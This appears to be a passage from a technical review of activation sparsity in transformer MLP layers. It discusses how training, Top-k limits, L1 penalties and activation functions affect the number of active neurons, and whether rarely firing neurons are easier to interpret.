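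If pre-activations start out centred on zero and rarely exceed 3.2 in size, about half of them are on the flat part before training, just as half of ReLU neurons start out inactive. In that case, training raised the share from about 50% to at least 70% in most layers, a smaller change than in a typical ReLU transformer.

Neurons might also gather on the flat part because they receive no gradient there and get stuck. Outside the flat part, these functions get steeper with distance, which the researchers chose to strengthen the effect, so neurons there receive large gradients and keep moving. In the small language model in *Bug or Feature²*, letting gradients pass through inactive ReLU neurons barely changed the share of negative pre-activations, which is evidence against this explanation for ReLU. Nobody has run the equivalent test with the shifted functions.

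SAM can make activations sparse even when inactive neurons have a nonzero slope. In their small network, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SAM also reduced the number of active neurons when they replaced ReLU with tanh or the absolute value. The absolute value has no flat part, and tanh is steepest where its output is zero, so SAM must have favoured small outputs in these cases, as its formula for ReLU suggests.

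### Changing the ratio to make models sparser

*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* uses the identity to design three changes to a transformer:

- **A floor under the normalization factors.** The learned factors that set the length of the MLP layer's input can't fall below 1, which keeps $\lVert x\rVert^2$ large.
- **An extra bias for each token position.** The model adds a small trainable vector to each input of the MLP layer. Because the positions don't share these vectors, gradient noise in them should disturb each token differently and push the layer towards flatter solutions.
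- **A new activation function, JSReLU.** It is zero for negative inputs and $z+z^2/2$ for positive ones. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and then keeps rising, so lowering an active neuron's pre-activation also lowers its slope. With ordinary ReLU, the slope stays at 1 until the neuron switches off, and gradient descent gets no signal from it.

In early experiments, the researchers also tried squared ReLU, whose slope rises continuously from 0. Large activations became rarer, but so did exact zeros, and many small activations remained. The researchers suspect that the slope near zero was too small to push these activations all the way to zero.

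The table shows the share of active neurons on test data after training with all three changes.

| Model and data | Ordinary ReLU | Modified | Relative reduction | Performance, ordinary → modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | 8.7% | 5.5% | 37% | accuracy 77.4% → 76.8% |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.7% | 4.1% | 28% | accuracy 79.8% → 79.8% |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54% | accuracy 54.8% → 54.6% |
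| ViT-Base, image–caption pairs | 9.2% | 7.5% | 18% | loss 0.98 → 1.07 |
| T5-Base, C4 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 40% | loss 4.88 → 4.78 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement in sparsity of at least 36% at inference. This holds for ViT-Base on ImageNet-1K and T5-Base on C4, but the improvement was smaller for Swin, another vision transformer, and for the model trained on captions. During training, the average share of active neurons fell by about half in T5-Base and by slightly more in ViT-Base. The modified ViT-Base and T5-Base were less sparse on test data than during training, which the paper calls sparsity overfitting. The researchers trained each model only once. Even the modified T5 had more than six times the share of active neurons in Li and colleagues' T5-Base.

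The changes can also make activations sparser in an already trained model. Over 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, they reduced the share of active neurons in T5-Base from 29.9% to 19.9%, with a loss of 4.61 compared with 4.59 after ordinary fine-tuning. In ViT-Base, the share rose from 8.7% to 10.2% with the changes and to 12.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower with the changes, at 74.5% compared with 77.2%.

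These gains are weak evidence that flatness causes sparsity, because the experiments changed three things at once, including the activation function. When the researchers trained a ViT without the floor or a limit on the extra biases, its sparsity improved much less, but that run also used looser gradient clipping and its training was unstable. In T5, the normalization factors were about the same with and without the floor, so the improvement there must come from the other two changes.

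The measurements of the modified ViT are also evidence against flatness as the cause of sparsity. Its normalization factors stayed close to their floor of 1, which suggests that they would have fallen well below 1 without the floor. The denominator of the ratio was larger than in the ordinary model, and augmented flatness, which the extra biases were meant to improve, stayed about the same.

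## What happens when a model is made sparser than it would be?

Transformers trained with as little as a thirtieth of the usual number of active neurons performed only slightly worse. Much of the activity in an ordinary ReLU transformer is therefore unnecessary, in the sense that a model trained without it does nearly as well. Extra sparsity also gave an image classifier some protection against noise, but this doesn't show that naturally occurring sparsity has the same benefit.

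In these experiments, the weights can adapt to the limit during training, so the results show how much activity a model needs to learn the task at all. Zeroing small activations after training shows how much the finished model depends on them.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Li and colleagues imposed sparsity with a small change to the MLP layer:

$$f(x)=V\,\mathrm{Top}_k\big(\sigma(K^\top x)\big).$$

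The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the neurons' input and output weights. In a Top-k Transformer, $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Every token therefore has at most $k$ nonzero activations from the first training step, whereas natural sparsity develops during training and holds only on average.

With a limit of $k=64$ active neurons per layer, T5 came close to the ordinary model's accuracy at filling in deleted text. The ordinary T5-Base activates 83 neurons per layer on average, so this limit is only moderately lower than average, but it is much tighter for the densest layer, which would otherwise have 369 active neurons. In T5-3B, a limit of 128 out of 16,384 neurons lowered accuracy by about 0.3%.

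ViT needed $k=256$ on ImageNet-21k, again with a drop of about 0.3%. This is more than the 194 neurons its layers activate on average, so the limit mainly affects tokens and layers with above-average activity. On ImageNet-1k, which has far fewer classes, $k=128$ gave 74.83% accuracy, against 74.85% for the ordinary model. Li and colleagues didn't retune the training settings for the Top-k models, so these results may understate how well such models can perform.

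The limits also show that a transformer can learn without the early phase in which half of its neurons are active.

### Robustness and calibration

Li and colleagues then compared the Top-128 ViT with an ordinary ViT under several kinds of noise.

| Test on ImageNet-1k | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy, 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
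| Accuracy, Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise in test images | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy, shot noise in test images | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Expected calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

The largest gain came with 80% random labels. After about 45,000 steps, the ordinary model began to overfit, and its accuracy fell on the evaluation set while still rising on the training set. The Top-128 model kept improving on the evaluation set until the end of training. The limit apparently made it harder to memorize wrong labels. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, so stopping the ordinary model before it overfits would probably remove part of the gain.

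The results for noisy images, averaged over five levels of severity, fit Bricken and colleagues' finding that inactive neurons can block noise. Li and colleagues, though, trained on clean images and added noise only during testing.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% probability to its answers on a group of images but gets only 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points. The Top-128 model's average gap was about a ninth smaller than the ordinary model's.

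All of these tests compare a sparse model with a sparser one, so they don't show that an ordinary ReLU transformer is more robust than a dense one would be. The benefit might even come from the limit restraining the tokens that would otherwise activate the most neurons, which natural sparsity doesn't do.

### Penalizing activity in language models

Cetin and colleagues left the number of active neurons free and made activity costly instead. They trained gated models with ReLU gates and added a penalty to the usual loss:

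$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{d_{\text{ff}}}\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}}|a_{l,i}| ,$$

where $a_{l,i}$ is the full activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and the penalty is averaged over tokens. This is an L1 penalty, the same type that makes SAE latents sparse.

An L1 penalty can switch neurons off completely. For an active neuron, $|a_i|=(g_i\cdot x)\,|u_i\cdot x|$, so the penalty pushes the gate's pre-activation down with a strength proportional to $|u_i\cdot x|$. Unlike the average push in Li and colleagues' theorem, this push doesn't fade as the pre-activation approaches zero. A model can also lower the penalty without switching neurons off, by shrinking its activations and enlarging its output weights, but the weight decay used in these runs discourages large weights.

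The table shows four versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 5,632 neurons per layer. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks.

| Training | $\lambda$ | Active neurons | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Penalty from the start | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Same, with dead neurons revived | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
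| Penalty phased in later | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

The penalty cut the number of active neurons from 911 to 29, or 0.5% of the layer, with almost no change in accuracy on the seven tasks. Loss rose by 0.042, which corresponds to a 4% rise in perplexity. Cetin and colleagues call the increase in loss negligible, but Luo and colleagues allow only a 1% rise in perplexity in their definition of functional sparsity, so by that standard some of the activity the penalty removed was useful. The tasks may be too coarse to detect the difference.

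A slightly stronger penalty reduced accuracy more clearly. The paper's main text reports almost no drop in task performance up to $\lambda=3\times10^{-5}$, but its detailed results show accuracy falling to 44.8% at that value. The accuracy of a version without gating fell by a similar amount, from 46.6% to 44.7%. At $\lambda=10^{-4}$, tokens activated fewer than one neuron per layer on average, but a small fraction of them still activated several hundred.

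Larger models needed fewer active neurons per layer. With $\lambda=2\times10^{-5}$, the average fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unpenalized models. The larger models had more layers, but not wider ones. The penalty on each activation was weaker in the larger models because the formula divides by the number of layers. But they also trained on more text, which may have contributed to the drop.

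*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports the same trend for a penalty applied to the gates during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. Loss barely rose even beyond 90% sparsity. The largest model in the comparison was sparser than the smallest by 6 percentage points without a penalty and by 10 points at one fixed penalty strength.

### What the penalty changes inside the model

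With the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons in Cetin and colleagues' model were dead, meaning inactive on all of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. Most of them died within the first 1,000 steps. But dead neurons account for little of the sparsity. If 30% of the neurons are dead and 0.5% of all neurons are active on the average token, the remaining neurons are active on an average of about 0.7% of tokens, compared with at least 16% for neurons in the unpenalized model.

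Cetin and colleagues also tried reviving the dead neurons. After every training step, they shrank the gate weights of these neurons by a tenth and added a little random noise. This prevented almost all neuron death, but the number of active neurons and the loss hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. The model evidently had enough neurons without the dead ones.

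In another run, the model trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps, then with one that rose over the next 5,000 steps to 15 times the recommended strength. Few neurons died, but the model finished with 108 active neurons, nearly four times as many as the model trained with the weaker penalty from the start. The two models had almost the same loss, so the number of active neurons depends on the course of training as well as on what the task requires.

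The penalty also moved activity to different layers, so a penalized model is not just an ordinary model with its weakest activations removed. Without the penalty, the number of active neurons peaked around layer 13. With the recommended penalty, it peaked around layer 6, and with the strongest penalty, it peaked twice, near the second layer and in the last.

### Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n

You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, imposed a limit on a model with GELU, which would otherwise have almost no exact zeros. They started from the design of Gemma-2 2B, a Google language model, and trained their version on the same data with the same procedure. Each MLP layer splits its input $x$ into two parts, $x_A$ with 1,024 coordinates and $x_B$ with the other 1,280, and computes

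$$f(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{GELU}\big(\max(0,\,k_i\cdot x_A-\theta)\big)\,(u_i\cdot x_B)\,v_i .$$

Only neurons whose value of $k_i\cdot x_A$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$ contribute. Finding the exact top $k$ would severely slow training, so You and colleagues estimate the threshold from the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the values $k_i\cdot x_A$ on each token. They set $\theta=m+1.4s$, which keeps the top 8% of a normal distribution. The values stayed close to normally distributed during training, and the share of active neurons stayed at about 8%, or 1,106 of 13,824.

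Training a ReLU model pushes pre-activations below a fixed threshold. Spark Transformer adjusts the threshold instead, and the share of active neurons it imposes is close to the 7.3% that Zhu and colleagues measured in Nemotron-H-8B, which has no imposed limit.

The sparser model scored about 0.9% lower than Gemma-2 on average across standard benchmarks. It also restricts each token's attention to at most 256 other tokens, but separate tests suggest that the small drop in quality comes from the MLP layers. In short training runs, the loss varied little when the model kept between 5% and 10% of neurons, but rose when it kept 3%.

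The layer's design mattered as well as the percentage of active neurons. When You and colleagues added the limits to Gemma-2 without splitting the inputs, the training loss was notably higher and the gap kept growing over the first 80,000 steps. They attribute the difference to the split. Another possible reason is the layer's width, since they used the parameters saved by splitting the inputs to make it 50% wider. At 8%, the wider layer has 1,106 active neurons, compared with about 740 at the original width of 9,216.

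Google has used a similar limit in a released model, Gemma 3n. PyTorch's *Beyond Quantization*, a community post by the company NimbleEdge, reports that Gemma 3n contains a version of Spark Transformer's threshold method. The configuration in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* page sets sparsity to 95% in the first 10 of 35 layers and to zero in the rest. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page explains that this number determines how many of the largest activations a layer keeps. With 16,384 neurons per layer, that leaves about 820 active in each of the first 10 layers. The limit is evidently practical in a released model, but we can't tell from Gemma 3n how much worse it makes the model, because Gemma 3n also differs from earlier Gemma models in many other ways.

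Not every part of a model tolerates such high sparsity. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, kept only the largest entries of the input to every weight matrix, including those in the attention layers. Models with about 40% sparsity matched dense ones. In their fitted formula, the part of the loss that depends on model size is proportional to

$$0.01+1.89\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.05}{1-S}\right),$$

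where $S$ is the sparsity. Compared with a dense model, this part is 3% larger at 40% sparsity but 57% larger at 90%. The early cost is small, then rises steeply. MLP neurons can evidently be much sparser than the other vectors in a transformer before the cost becomes serious.

An inactive neuron still requires some computation, which limits the speed gain from sparsity. In Cetin and colleagues' model with 29 active neurons, 99.5% of activations were zero, but the model processed text only about 18% faster. The program could skip the second factor and the output weights of inactive neurons, but it still had to compute every gate to find the active ones. Spark Transformer reduces this computation by using fewer than half of the input coordinates to choose the neurons.

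### How much of the ordinary activity carries information?

A small number of active neurons can carry a lot of information, because which neurons are active is itself informative. There are about $2^{258}$ ways to choose 29 neurons out of 5,632, so the choice could carry up to 258 bits, while specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 49,152 takes fewer than 16. Choosing 911 neurons could carry about 3,600 bits. Real layers use far less of this capacity because their neurons don't vary independently, but the calculation helps explain why removing 97% of the activity harms the model so little.

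The experiments show that an ordinary ReLU transformer activates many more neurons than it needs for nearly the same performance, so a count of active neurons overstates how many separate pieces of information a token requires. This doesn't necessarily mean that 97% of the activity in the unpenalized model is meaningless. Several neurons may carry the same information, in which case a model can learn to manage with one of them. The unpenalized model may also use its extra neurons to predict slightly better, as its lower loss suggests.

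Making the language models sparser usually raised the loss a little, so these results give little reason to think that sparsity itself improves prediction. A direct test of whether natural sparsity is useful would force a ReLU transformer to keep more neurons active than it normally would. The nearest existing evidence is that Luo and colleagues' SiLU models performed about as well as their much sparser ReLU models. This suggests that natural sparsity is mostly a by-product of training with ReLU and has little effect on ordinary performance.

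## Is a neuron that fires rarely easier to interpret?

Some rarely active neurons are very easy to interpret, but a low firing rate doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one thing. The clearest examples of easy ones are neurons in OPT that respond to a single word. In models trained to use only one neuron at a time, however, neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

The simplest way to connect sparse neurons with sparse features is to suppose that each neuron detects one feature. If most features are rare, most neurons will then be rarely active, and the texts that activate a neuron should have something obvious in common. Neurons that mix several features should be active more often. Let a neuron's firing rate $r$ be the share of tokens on which it is active, and suppose it is active whenever any of $m$ features is present. If feature $j$ occurs on a share $p_j$ of tokens,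 then

$$\max_j p_j\;\le\;r\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j .$$

A neuron that fires rarely can't be responding to every instance of a common feature, but it could respond to a mixture of rare ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text. A neuron that is active on 2.7% of tokens, like the average neuron in T5-Base, could respond to 20 unrelated topics that are each as common as Arabic script.

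Even a clear link between rare firing and interpretability would not show that most neurons have a feature of their own. If every neuron responded to a random handful of features, the neurons with the fewest features would still tend to fire least often and be the easiest to interpret.

### Word detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues searched the first half of each OPT model for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if, for some group of one to five tokens, each token activated it at least 95% of the time and the group accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

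The effects of these neurons are often interpretable too. The output vector of the "weather" neuron makes words like "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next, and makes "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors also make the tokens that activate them less likely. Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons remove information about the current word from the token's vector once it is no longer needed.

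Token detectors are most common in large models, whose early layers also have the least active neurons, as predicted. But even in the largest OPT model, fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in the first half are token detectors. If 70% of the others were dead, token detectors would still make up only about 1.5% of the living neurons. The search also selected neurons for responding to very few tokens, so we can't tell from it what a typical rarely active neuron does.

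How often a word-detecting neuron fires depends on how common its word is. One neuron in the largest model detects "he", "him" and "himself". It must fire far more often than the "weather" neuron, but it is no harder to interpret.

Some OPT neurons are easy to interpret even though they fire fairly often. They respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the text's content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover all 2,048 positions, so on full-length texts the average neuron of the ten must be active on at least 10% of tokens.

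The older evidence doesn't depend on rarity either. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* found that neurons' input weights correlate with patterns people can recognize, even though the average neuron in the paper's model was active much more often than in T5. The patterns are shallow in the lower layers and more often about meaning in the upper ones.

A neuron that is inactive in one sample of text can still have a recognizable role. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to estimate how first-layer neurons respond to the surrounding context. It found hundreds that respond to high-level properties of the context, including some that were inactive throughout the sample.

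### Small circuits in Llama

Researchers have also traced particular abilities to small groups of neurons, called circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the neurons that contributed most, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

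Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference. When they instead replaced those neurons' activations with their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same performance.

They then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

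So some neurons have a clear and consistent role, at least for one type of question. But Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons matter for a task, not how often each neuron is active. Their method can leave out a neuron that is strongly active on every token, because replacing a constant activation with its average changes nothing. A neuron in the circuit may also be active on many unrelated texts. And the 23 neurons were chosen for their meaningful descriptions, so they are weak evidence about the other 234.

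### How interpretable are ordinary neurons?

Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with SAE latents in a one-layer ReLU transformer with 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One of the researchers rated randomly selected neurons and latents without knowing which were which. Earlier ratings had relied on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, which can make a neuron with several meanings seem to have only one. This time, the rater saw examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation and scored each level separately.

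| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the output tokens made more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, are the effects on them clearly different in size? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply when all the output tokens fit. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not suggest what the typical neuron represented.

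Latents also did better than neurons in an automated test. Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron or latent, then used it to judge which output tokens the neuron or latent would make more likely. Its accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that most neurons in the model were hard to interpret, but those neurons did not fire rarely. On the random texts in the automated test, the average neuron was active on 46% of tokens, close to the 50% expected before training. The true rate may be lower, since latents averaged 12% on the same texts, though most of them are active on no more than one token in a thousand. Either way, the latents were much less active than the neurons, so the comparison is compatible with rarity making a unit easier to interpret, but it can't separate the effect of rarity from other differences between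 neurons and latents.

The least active latents were the hardest to interpret. Some of the SAEs had two clusters of latents, one active on roughly one token in 100,000 and the other on one in ten million. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues report that almost all of the first cluster was interpretable and almost none of the second. They think the second cluster is an artefact of how SAEs train, but it shows that a unit can fire extremely rarely without meaning anything.

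### Rare neurons with several meanings

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from an earlier attempt at Anthropic to build models without superposition. The researchers forced activations to be sparse during training, in some models allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. A layer with one active neuron can't represent a feature as a combination of neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

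Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explain this with a toy model. Suppose there are four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so mixing two features gives better predictions.

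The same reasoning works for a large layer. Suppose there are $n$ such features and $k$ neurons, exactly one of which is active on each token, and neuron $i$ covers $m_i$ features. The average loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m_i}{n}\ln m_i ,$$

which is lowest when all neurons cover the same number of features. With 5,120 features and 512 neurons, each neuron should cover ten, for a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. If 511 neurons covered one feature each and the last covered the remaining 4,609, the loss would be about 7.6. In the better arrangement, every neuron is active on only 0.2% of tokens and has ten unrelated meanings.

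In an ordinary ReLU transformer, several neurons are active at once. If one neuron is on for A or B and another for A or C, the two together identify A. This gives the model another way to use neurons with mixed meanings, so it doesn't support the prediction either. The toy calculation depends on the loss. With squared error, a neuron dedicated to one feature can do as well as a mixed one, or better, but language models normally train with cross-entropy, for which mixing is an advantage.

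The sparse-feature view gives a reason to expect rarely firing neurons with mixed meanings, because features that almost never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. In the one-layer model, the neuron whose activity best matched Arabic text responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A passage is seldom in two of these languages at once, so other neurons and the surrounding text can usually indicate which language it is.

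### Softmax linear units

If sparse activity makes neurons easier to interpret, encouraging it during training should help. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this with a new activation function, SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i=z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

SoLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by its softmax weight, which is large only for pre-activations among the highest in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress the rest. Pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. A single pre-activation of 4 among three zeros stays at about 3.8, while four pre-activations of 1 each shrink to 0.25. This makes it advantageous to represent a feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over many. SoLU rarely produces exact zeros, so the sparsity is approximate.

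Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it. Raters counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

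In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognize.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from sparser activity. SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, so Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalization step after it, which restored performance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models on interpretability. Normalization doesn't suppress weakly active neurons as SoLU does, so something other than sparsity may have contributed. Elhage and colleagues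 also didn't report how often individual neurons were active.

The extra normalization may have let features that SoLU suppressed return. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, so it undoes any shrinking that affects the whole vector equally. Consider two tokens in a layer of four neurons:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
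| After SoLU | 1.96, 1.96, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 |
| After normalization | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The activity on the second token looks negligible after SoLU, but normalization makes it as strong as the activity on the first. The raters saw the activations before normalization, while the rest of the model used the normalized ones, so a feature spread over many neurons could affect the output while remaining almost invisible to the raters.

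Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalization. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which group each example came from. But the result fits the loss of performance without normalization, which suggests that the hidden features were useful and that suppressing them made the model worse.

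The researchers later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore best read as a change in what neurons' strongest activations look like.

OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that training models with different activation functions improved the explanations' scores.

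### Scores after removing weak activations

The obvious test is to rank a ReLU model's neurons by firing rate and check whether those that fire less often are easier to interpret. Neither the OPT study nor Anthropic's two rating studies report such a ranking. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer by scoring the same neurons with and without their weaker activations. To remove the weaker ones, it kept only the ten largest activations on each token in a middle layer of two gated models. The average neuron was then active on about 0.1% of tokens, and nearly all the neurons were still active on at least one.

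A language model summarized the texts that activated each neuron, then used the summary to predict whether that neuron would be active on new text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Model | All activations | Ten largest only | SAE latents | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Removing the weaker activations closed about 85% of the gap between neurons and SAE latents in both models. The paper still calls the effect generally small, and the scores varied widely. Ordinary Gemma neurons scored only 0.03 higher than neurons in an untrained model, so the test doesn't distinguish meaningful from meaningless activity very well.

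A higher score can also come from an easier task. Without the cutoff, the explanation has to account for every positive activation, however small. With the cutoff, it only has to cover the strongest activations, which are usually the most consistent. The experiment shows that neurons look easier to interpret when their weak activations are ignored. Neurons that naturally fire rarely may not have the same advantage, because all of their activations count.

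The weak activations also carried information. The ten largest activations explained only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in Llama's. The accuracy of simple classifiers that used the neurons to detect properties such as sentiment fell from 82.7% to 76.8% in Gemma and from 87.6% to 83.2% in Llama.

One of the researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen Gemma neurons of each type and found a recognizable pattern in 14 when all activations were included, and in 18 when only the ten largest per token counted. Chance could easily produce a difference of four neurons in samples of this size. In the same test, only 15 of 50 SAE latents had a recognizable pattern.

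## Does sparsity of neurons imply sparsity of features?

Sparsity of neurons does not imply sparsity of features, because a layer can have few active neurons while every feature is active. The converse also fails, since a single active feature can activate most of the neurons. The two kinds of sparsity occur together if each feature activates few neurons and weak interference does not activate any. Superposition favors learning this arrangement, but training can also produce sparse neurons without superposition.

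### Counting neurons and counting features

In the sparse-feature picture, the vector that enters an MLP layer is $x=\sum_j f_j w_j$. Feature $j$ contributes $f_j\,(k_i\cdot w_j)$ to the pre-activation of neuron $i$. If $W$ is the matrix with entries $W_{ij}=k_i\cdot w_j$, the layer's activations are

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wf+b).$$

The neurons are sparse if most entries of $a$ are zero, and the features are sparse if most entries of $f$ are zero. (The layer may also compute new features, which $f$ leaves out.)

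Suppose the entries of $W$ are independent standard normal numbers and the squares of the $f_j$ add up to 1. Layer normalization roughly ensures the second condition. Each neuron's pre-activation, before the bias is added, is then a standard normal number, no matter which features are active or how many. The table compares two tokens in a layer with 3,072 neurons. One token has 1,000 active features, each with a strength of 0.032, and the other has one active feature with a strength of 1.

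| | Active neurons, bias 0 | Active neurons, bias −2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 features active | 50% (1,536) | 2.3% (70) |
| One feature active | 50% (1,536) | 2.3% (70) |

With a bias of −2, the mean pre-activation is two standard deviations below zero, and only about 70 neurons are active even when all the features are active. With no bias, a single feature activates half the layer. In this example, the number of active neurons depends only on the bias, not on the number of active features.

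The bias represents the downward shift of pre-activations that training produces in ReLU transformers. The sparse vision transformers that Li and colleagues trained on random pixels come close to a real example of dense features with sparse neurons, because no dictionary of reasonable size can accurately describe such images as a sum of a few directions. But a network could still compute some sparse features from noise.

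Trained networks can also combine sparse features with dense neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct sparse features from a hidden ReLU layer. When this layer had biases, training made them all positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Reconstruction doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU could only make it harder. A transformer's MLP layer has to compute something nonlinear, so it need not behave this way.

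The rows of the table differ in which neurons are active. If one of 1,000 features is present at a time, always at the same strength, the layer has at most 1,000 patterns of activity. With a bias of −2, each neuron responds to about 23 unrelated features. If all the features are present and their strengths vary from token to token, almost every token has its own pattern. Evidence about features therefore has to come from the patterns rather than from the number of active neurons.

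A ReLU layer can make dense inputs look sparse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which an untrained two-layer MLP received either sparse features in superposition or Gaussian noise. At the same accuracy, sparse autoencoders could describe the outputs only slightly more sparsely when the inputs had sparse features than when they were noise.

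### Why superposition favours a negative bias

The case for a link starts from how a ReLU affects interference between features. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability $p$ and has strength 1 when present. The network stores $h=f_1-f_2$ and reads the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network misses both.

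The expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ if the network stores one feature and always reads the other as absent. At $p=1\%$, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, but at $p=50\%$ sharing no longer helps. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the readout with the ReLU explains 99% at $p=1\%$.

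Larger sets of features usually have some positive overlaps, which ReLU alone does not remove. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the readout for feature $i$ is

$$r_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+b_i).$$

This is the formula for an MLP neuron whose input weights match the direction of one feature. If only feature $j$ is present, with a strength of 1, and all features are equally important, the squared error is

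$$\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_j\rVert^2+b_j)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_i)^2 .$$

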